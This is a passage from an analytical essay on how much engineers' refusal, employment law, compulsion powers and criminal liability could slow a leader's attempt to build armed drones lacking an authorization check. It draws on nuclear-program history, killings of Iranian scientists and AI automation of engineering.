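The United States later lost some of this knowledge by accident. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish a submarine missile warhead containing a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, the weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Production problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year and cost $69 million.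 Engineers at Los Alamos eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known the impurity was important, so even better records would not have included it.

Fogbank shows that one missing skill can cause a lot of trouble, but also that a rich government can recover from it. The agency spent the money and got its material after a year's wait. The uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe would take much longer, because a whole generation of designers would have to disappear. Engineers who refuse to build a replacement weapon still have their knowledge. They can withhold it at once, but the leader also knows exactly whom to pressure.

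### Do bullied scientists build more slowly?

Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that such pressure can ruin a project. He begins by asking why later countries took longer than earlier ones to build their first bombs, even though nuclear technology is decades old and widely understood.

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time for those that succeeded | Fastest and slowest success |
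|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 to 1964 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years | 3 and 15 years |
| 1970 to 2001 | 10 | 3, with Iran undecided | About 17 years | 5 and 29 years |

Hymans attributes the change to management. Building a bomb requires large numbers of scientists and engineers to do difficult, meticulous work for years, and he thinks they do it well out of professional pride. Rulers who respect their judgment get good results. In states with weak institutions, nothing stops a ruler from interfering, setting impossible deadlines or threatening people, and this destroys the professionalism the project depends on. Most countries that have sought the bomb since 1970 had weak institutions. He finds that none of the other explanations he considers, including the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, military threats and lack of money, accounts for the pattern.

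Hymans acknowledges that every list of past nuclear projects is unreliable, because governments hid the projects and researchers disagree about when they began. The average of 17 years comes from only three countries. South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

Hymans's causal argument has drawn more serious objections. In a roundtable by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union had the kind of personal rule that should have produced failure, yet it completed the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history. China also succeeded under Mao. Hymans answers that leaders in both countries left their nuclear scientists alone. Fuhrmann replies that this supports the claim about management but weakens the claim that a country's institutions determine how its scientists are managed. He also thinks Hymans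 dismisses political will too quickly, since the Americans built their bomb during the largest war in history.

Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, questions Hymans's account of Iraq. Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blames Jafar, the physicist who ran the enrichment program after his release from detention. Jafar kept his staff from sharing information and preferred an unproven component to a method the Americans had shown to work. The worst interference began only in 1987, when Saddam's son-in-law took control. Slow progress may therefore have partly provoked the interference, the reverse of what Hymans proposes. Kampani adds that Iraq built missiles and chemical weapons under the same ruler.

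Hymans argues convincingly that bad management can waste years, but the Soviet record is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that threats make scientists fail. Beria threatened people constantly and still got an atomic bomb in four years, though he had a proven American design to copy. Iraq's missiles are a better comparison for armed drones than its failed bomb, and they suggest that a brutal government can build a less demanding weapon.

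### The killings of Iranian scientists

Israel has tried to slow Iran's nuclear program by killing the people who work on it. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers widely believed to be working for Israel killed four Iranian scientists and engineers. They also wounded the physicist Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization about three months later. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons.

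Iran's enrichment program grew despite the killings. Within weeks of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of it. But enrichment is a poor measure of how far Fakhrizadeh's death set Iran back, because he specialized in weapons. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its organized weapons work in 2003 and not resumed it. If the killings removed skills that Iran would need to design a bomb, the loss would have become visible only when Iran tried to design one.

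In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 scientists, including Abbasi, during a 12-day war in which it and the United States also bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press (AP) that the loss of the whole group had set the program back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear proliferation, told the AP that the blueprints would survive and that less qualified successors would eventually finish the job. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons expert, suggested that Israel may also have wanted to frighten others away from such work.

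The ambassador had an obvious interest in calling the attack a success, but Fitzpatrick also expected some delay, so their views differ less than they seem to. In July 2025, the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by up to two years. That estimate includes the effects of both the wrecked centrifuges and the deaths, and nobody can reliably separate them. The war that began in February 2026 has made it even harder to learn what the 2025 killings achieved.

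The killings show that a government can lose many of its senior experts and continue their work, if it has spent decades training others. They are probably weaker evidence of how colleagues would respond to a refusal. Iranians could see the dead scientists as martyrs and take their places out of patriotism, whereas fourteen senior scientists who publicly refused to build a weapon would give their juniors an example of refusing.

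### Copied software and purchased parts

An atomic bomb requires material that takes years to produce, while most parts of a small armed drone are sold commercially. A trained AI model is a file that takes minutes to copy, and software can stay in use after the people who wrote it stop working on it, as Google's Maven algorithms did when another company took over their maintenance. The leader also already has the code for the main army's weapons, and the engineers who wrote it cannot take it back by refusing to work on the replacement.

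Software still involves tacit knowledge. The engineers who wrote a drone's targeting code know why they chose a particular setting, which sensor gives false readings in the rain, and which odd-looking lines prevent a crash. A new team will learn some of this only by breaking things. Losing this knowledge would be a serious weakness against an army that jams radio links and changes its tactics every few weeks, but it would matter much less against an unarmed crowd.

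The effect of refusal also depends heavily on how the original designers built the authorization check. If it is a few lines of code, a competent programmer can remove it without understanding the rest of the weapon. If the arming circuit sits in a tamper-resistant chip that will not work without the authorizers' cryptographic keys, the leader needs people who can design and test a new circuit, and there are fewer of them. Designers can therefore make refusal more effective by building a check that takes scarce skills to remove.

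For most of the work, though, the German firms are a better comparison than the nuclear programs. They filled most of the gap within a year, without a government's money or its power to move people between projects. A refusal by drone engineers could plausibly delay a leader by some months. The delay would be longer if the weapon had to defeat an army, or if the few people who understood the arming circuit all refused.

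### When AI does the engineering

AI is already doing much of this kind of work at the companies that develop it. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes most of the company's code, and OpenAI has said that it aims to automate AI research. AI agents are much better at some tasks than others, people still direct and review their work, and someone must test a weapon's hardware. But in the staffing model, if a tool lets three engineers do the work of eight, blocking the project takes refusals from eight of the ten specialists instead of three.

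The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026) that researchers at the leading AI companies have great leverage now because nobody else can train better models, and that they will lose it once AI can do AI research. Lovely urged them to use it before then, and saw the vote by DeepMind's British staff to unionize as a start. The argument is plausible, but their leverage had not stopped Google from signing its Pentagon contract, and Lovely conceded that they probably could not stop their employers from automating AI research. Engineers at a weapons contractor have never had as much bargaining power as star AI researchers, and a leader could replace them with the same AI systems.

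## Law: what staff may refuse and what a state may compel

American law lets almost any civilian engineer quit a weapons project, but it gives much less protection to one who wants to refuse the work and keep the job. In Russia and China, even quitting can be difficult. A leader may eventually ignore the law, but until then it largely determines what happens to people who refuse.

### Refusing without losing the job

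Most American employees work at will, which means their employer may fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. Most states forbid firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. The Texas Supreme Court adopted that rule in 1985 in the case of a deckhand who said he was fired for refusing to pump a boat's bilges illegally. The rule protects an engineer who refuses to leave out an authorization check only if a statute makes leaving it out a crime.

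Religious objectors have more legal protection. US federal law requires employers to accommodate them unless doing so would be a substantial burden, and it can also cover moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at an Indiana factory after it moved him to a department that made tank turrets. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits, but he still had to find another job.

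The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection," whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover political appeals, but not those too remote from employees' interests at work. A petition against killing civilians may therefore be unprotected, while one about what work employees must do is more likely to be protected. Microsoft employees made both arguments in their letter against the military HoloLens. The Act does not cover managers, such as the directors who signed the 2026 Google letter.

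Even lawful strikers may lose their positions to permanent replacements, so striking is risky for anyone who is easy to replace. Employees who occupy an office, work slowly, or refuse one assignment while being paid for the rest of their work generally have no protection. British law, which would govern the research strikes proposed at DeepMind, also protects only disputes mainly about employment matters.

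Federal employees commit a crime if they strike. But an agency may not punish them for refusing an order that would make them break a law, rule or regulation. If a regulation required the authorization check, government testers could lawfully refuse to approve a weapon that lacked it, at least until the leader repealed the regulation.

### Reporting the weapon

US law protects defense contractor employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a breach of the law on a contract or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It does not cover leaks to the press or much intelligence work.

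Congress had passed no whistleblower law specifically for AI workers by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed the proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody had broken a law. An engineer who thinks a missing authorization check is dangerous but legal would need that protection.

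California's AI safety law protects reports of a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who can use the law. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so the programmer who deletes the check may not qualify.

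New York's protections are broader. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report dangerous practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. A state attorney general does not answer to the president, which is an advantage if the president orders the weapon. But an engineer cannot lawfully send classified information to the attorney general.

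Staff with security clearances are the least free to report what they know, though they often have the most to report. Giving secrets to a journalist can lead to years in prison. Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, was sentenced to more than five years for leaking one report about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Staff who lose a clearance usually lose their job too. An agency may not revoke a clearance to punish a lawful report, but appeals stay largely within the executive branch because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that an outside board could not review the substance of a clearance decision.

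Inspectors general, who are supposed to receive many of these reports, are also vulnerable. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

Private agreements can silence people who know no state secrets. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few employees would risk that much. Kokotajlo was also free to discuss his concerns partly because they did not involve a classified weapon.

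### Ordering a company to build it

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, is the main American law for compelling companies to do defense work. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may make a company accept a defense contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. The power does not apply to "contracts of employment," so the president can order a manufacturer to deliver drones but cannot use this power to make an engineer stay and build them. The Department of the Interior repeated the exclusion this December in its new rules for energy contracts, the *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026).

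Anyone who willfully disobeys such an order risks a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. An executive facing prosecution has reason to dismiss objectors and hire replacements, so an order to the company still puts pressure on its engineers. But if everyone able to do the work has quit, the executive can argue that the company is unable rather than unwilling to deliver.

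Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government's authority under the Act is strongest when it wants an existing product sooner. It is much less clear whether the government can demand something the company does not make. Regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department overrides this.

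Rozenshtein thinks the Act's breadth arguably favors the government if it wants an existing AI model without the supplier's contractual limits. Forcing a company to retrain the model would be harder to justify, because the result looks like a new product. A New York judge refused a comparable request to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, although that case involved a weaker law. Forcing the company to retrain the model might also violate its freedom of speech.

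A drone without its authorization check falls between these cases. The airframe and motor are the same, but someone must redesign the arming logic. A weapons contractor would probably have a weaker case than Anthropic, since armed forces normally specify what their weapons must do. If the check were only a software setting, the contractor would struggle to argue that removing it creates a new product.

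A company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which the court can do within days. But Rozenshtein points out that the threat of an order may be enough to change a company's behavior. In Anthropic's case the government never needed a ruling on the Act, because it punished the company by other means.

Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property and settle labor disputes lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. These powers will expire again on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The Congressional Research Service's *The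 DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending bill that would limit the power to order priority work to declared emergencies and disasters. This limit would not restrain a president much, because the president can declare the emergency.

An older law, part of the Selective Service Act and titled *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, lets the president order military goods that Congress has already authorized and seize the plant of an owner who refuses. Orders above $25 million require notice to Congress and a wait of 60 days while it is in session. Three hundred drones at $50,000 each would cost $15 million, so a leader could avoid the wait. But the law does not require the plant's employees to keep working, and it preserves their employment-law protections, so the leader could seize the factory and still have no one who understands the arming circuit.

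### Drafting the engineers

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids involuntary servitude, and the Supreme Court has relied on it to strike down laws that in effect made quitting a job a crime. But the Court ruled in 1918 that a military draft is not involuntary servitude. The government could therefore compel an engineer to work on the weapon by drafting them into the military, which it cannot do under the Defense Production Act.

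During the Manhattan Project, the army assigned technically trained soldiers to Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, including the young men who ran calculations for Feynman. Unlike Rotblat, they could not resign. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order faces a court-martial. Conscientious objection would not help most engineers, because the Supreme Court decided in 1971 that an objector must oppose all wars. Someone willing to work on air defense but not on an unchecked drone does not qualify.

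The government's power to draft people expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Normally, only men aged 18 to 25 must register, which leaves out most experienced engineers, so a leader trying to draft them would want a law that selects people by skill. Congress has resisted drafting civilians for industry even in wartime. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in 1944 and 1945, and the Senate rejected the final version.

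The threat of the draft can still pressure people who stay in civilian jobs. In June 1941, workers at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in California struck over pay. Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to take over the plant, and draft officials moved to cancel the strikers' exemptions from military service. Production resumed within days. But those workers wanted better pay, and people who objected to building the aircraft might have held out longer.

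### Russia and China

Russia has prosecuted some of the weapons scientists it most needs. Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk worked at an institute in Novosibirsk on hypersonic flight, the technology behind missiles that President Vladimir Putin has called unrivaled. Courts convicted both men of treason in 2024 and sentenced them to 14 and 15 years. Authorities arrested a third senior scientist at the institute, Valery Zvegintsev, in 2023. Colleagues said in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for secrets.

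These scientists' cases show that valuable expertise is poor protection against a treason charge, which can now bring a life sentence. A whistleblower who told a foreign journalist about a replacement weapon could face the same charge. The cases do not show what Russia does to people who refuse to work, because none of these scientists had refused. The prosecutions also harm the government, since the open letter warned that good students were avoiding the field and young researchers were leaving.

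Russian engineers also have practical reasons not to quit. A job in a defense plant can exempt a man from mobilization, and he may lose the exemption when he leaves. People who have handled state secrets can face restrictions on foreign travel for years afterward. A law passed in July 2022 bars companies from refusing certain military contracts and lets the government impose overtime on their staff.

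The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some staff at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company held their passports. These limits seem designed to keep knowledge in the country. They do not force anyone to build a weapon, but they remove the option of quitting to work abroad, which many of Germany's best physicists took in 1933.

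China could also compel the work directly. Its 2010 mobilization law makes most men from 18 to 60 and women from 18 to 55 liable for defense service once the government mobilizes. Unlike an American president, a Chinese leader would not need a new law to call up experienced engineers.

### When building the weapon is a crime

After the Second World War, Allied courts tried people who had supplied the Nazi regime as well as those who had killed for it, and what the defendants knew often decided the verdict.

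| Defendant | Role | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, 1946 | Ran a firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps | Executed | The court concluded that they knew what the gas was for |
| Joachim Drosihn, 1946 | Technician at the same firm | Acquitted | No evidence that he could influence the supply |
| IG Farben managers, 1948 | Helped oversee the company that controlled Zyklon B | Acquitted on this charge | No proof that they knew about the killings |
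| Frans van Anraat, 2005 to 2009 | Sold Iraq an ingredient for mustard gas | 16.5 years in prison | Dutch courts found that he knew Iraq would use it in chemical weapons |

Drosihn's acquittal is the most relevant to engineers because, like him, most have little influence over who receives a weapon. But an integration engineer who removes the authorization check has more control over the result than Drosihn did. Making weapons was not itself the crime. The American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp and his directors of waging aggressive war but convicted most of them for using forced labor.

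Several industrialists pleaded necessity, arguing that the Nazi regime would have punished them for refusing forced workers. In Friedrich Flick's trial, the judges accepted this defense for four of the six defendants but rejected it for Flick and Bernhard Weiss, who had sought extra prisoners to build more freight cars. In Krupp's trial, the judges decided that fear of losing a factory did not excuse the mistreatment of thousands of people. An engineer who feared only dismissal would probably fail with this defense too, while one whose family was in danger would have a much stronger case.

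An engineer today could be liable for aiding murder or crimes against humanity if they knowingly helped the leader attack a parliament or crowd. The International Criminal Court's statute requires a person who assists a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, while some other international courts have required only knowledge and a substantial contribution. An engineer who believed a cover story about border defense would probably not be liable under either test, and a machinist who made motor housings almost certainly would not be.

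Compartmentalization therefore shields staff from prosecution, in addition to protecting the project from them. This gives engineers a reason not to ask what the weapon is for, although American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as having known it. Anyone on the team could make ignorance harder to claim by sending colleagues a written warning that the check is missing.

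Prosecution is also likely only if the leader falls. A president could pardon the engineers for federal crimes and for local crimes in Washington, where an attack on Congress would take place. Tesch was executed because Germany had lost. Engineers who expect the leader to win will fear imprisonment by the leader more than a later trial.

### Making refusal easier

One proposal is a contractual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Federal law already gives prison employees and contractors a similar right to decline to take part in executions if doing so would violate their moral or religious convictions. A contractual right could matter a good deal for scarce specialists, because a few more refusals can leave a project short of staff. For ordinary software engineers, it would mostly help the employer move objectors elsewhere. A leader willing to break the law could also break the contract,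 and a court might not award compensation until long after the attack.

Protected reporting is more likely to be useful before a leader openly breaks the law, because the person reporting may need only days. It works best if the recipient is outside the leader's control and can act on the report. Sending the same report to a congressional committee from each party and a court would be safer than relying on an inspector general whom the leader can dismiss. No statute can stop a leader from arresting the whistleblower afterward, but the recipients would still have the report.

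Companies could also stop silencing former staff. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, spoke out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori was prepared to lose her job but saw being sued by Google as a different kind of risk. In November, an executive told Google's British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. This makes speaking out less risky, but Google could reverse the decision, as it reversed its weapons pledge. The decision also has no effect on official secrecy, which a leader would use to keep staff quiet.

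Professional codes could strengthen the norm against removing an authorization check, but they have limited legal force. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had objected to testing a drug that contained saccharin. The court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee, but it rejected personal morals as grounds for protection. Most American software engineers have no professional license, so they would face little penalty for breaking a code.

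A government can also override a professional code. North Carolina's medical board announced in 2007 that it would discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's supreme court ruled two years later that it could not, because state law required a doctor to be present. The dispute helped halt executions while it lasted. Engineers who cited a code might similarly delay the work by some months, if the leader still felt obliged to wait for the courts.

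The most ambitious proposal is a formal veto for researchers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions set up committees that could block the transfer or use of AI research, but not the research itself or its publication. Grounds for a veto would include credible military integration, surveillance of marginalized groups and violations of international law. Representatives of the people at risk would share power with technical experts, and the rules would allow appeals and protect objectors from retaliation. Universities could write the veto into licenses, and funding agencies could make it a condition of grants.

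Sahoo and colleagues use a simple model to explain why ethics reviews fail without a veto. If *n* actors share responsibility and each coordinates with probability *α*, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*^(*n* − 1) / *n*. With their default values of six actors and 0.95, that is about 13 percent. They set the share to 100 percent when there is a veto. They therefore assume that people will obey the veto, which is the main doubt if a leader is trying to escape an authorization check.

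The precedents that Sahoo and colleagues cite are also weaker than they suggest. Ethics boards for medical research can stop a study, but governments back them with rules and money, and the paper acknowledges that the boards have no say over how others use the findings. Governments impose export controls on companies, so a leader could waive them. The military trigger is also broad enough to block an air defense system, the case where the democratic objection to refusal is strongest. A narrower trigger, such as the removal of an authorization check that the legislature requires, would largely avoid that objection.

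Sahoo and colleagues recognize that hostile actors could take control of a veto committee. A leader could also ignore the committee and give the code to a contractor that has none. The veto would be harder to bypass if the weapon accepted new software only with a cryptographic key held by the committee. But the key would be another authorization check, and the leader could order engineers to build a weapon without it.
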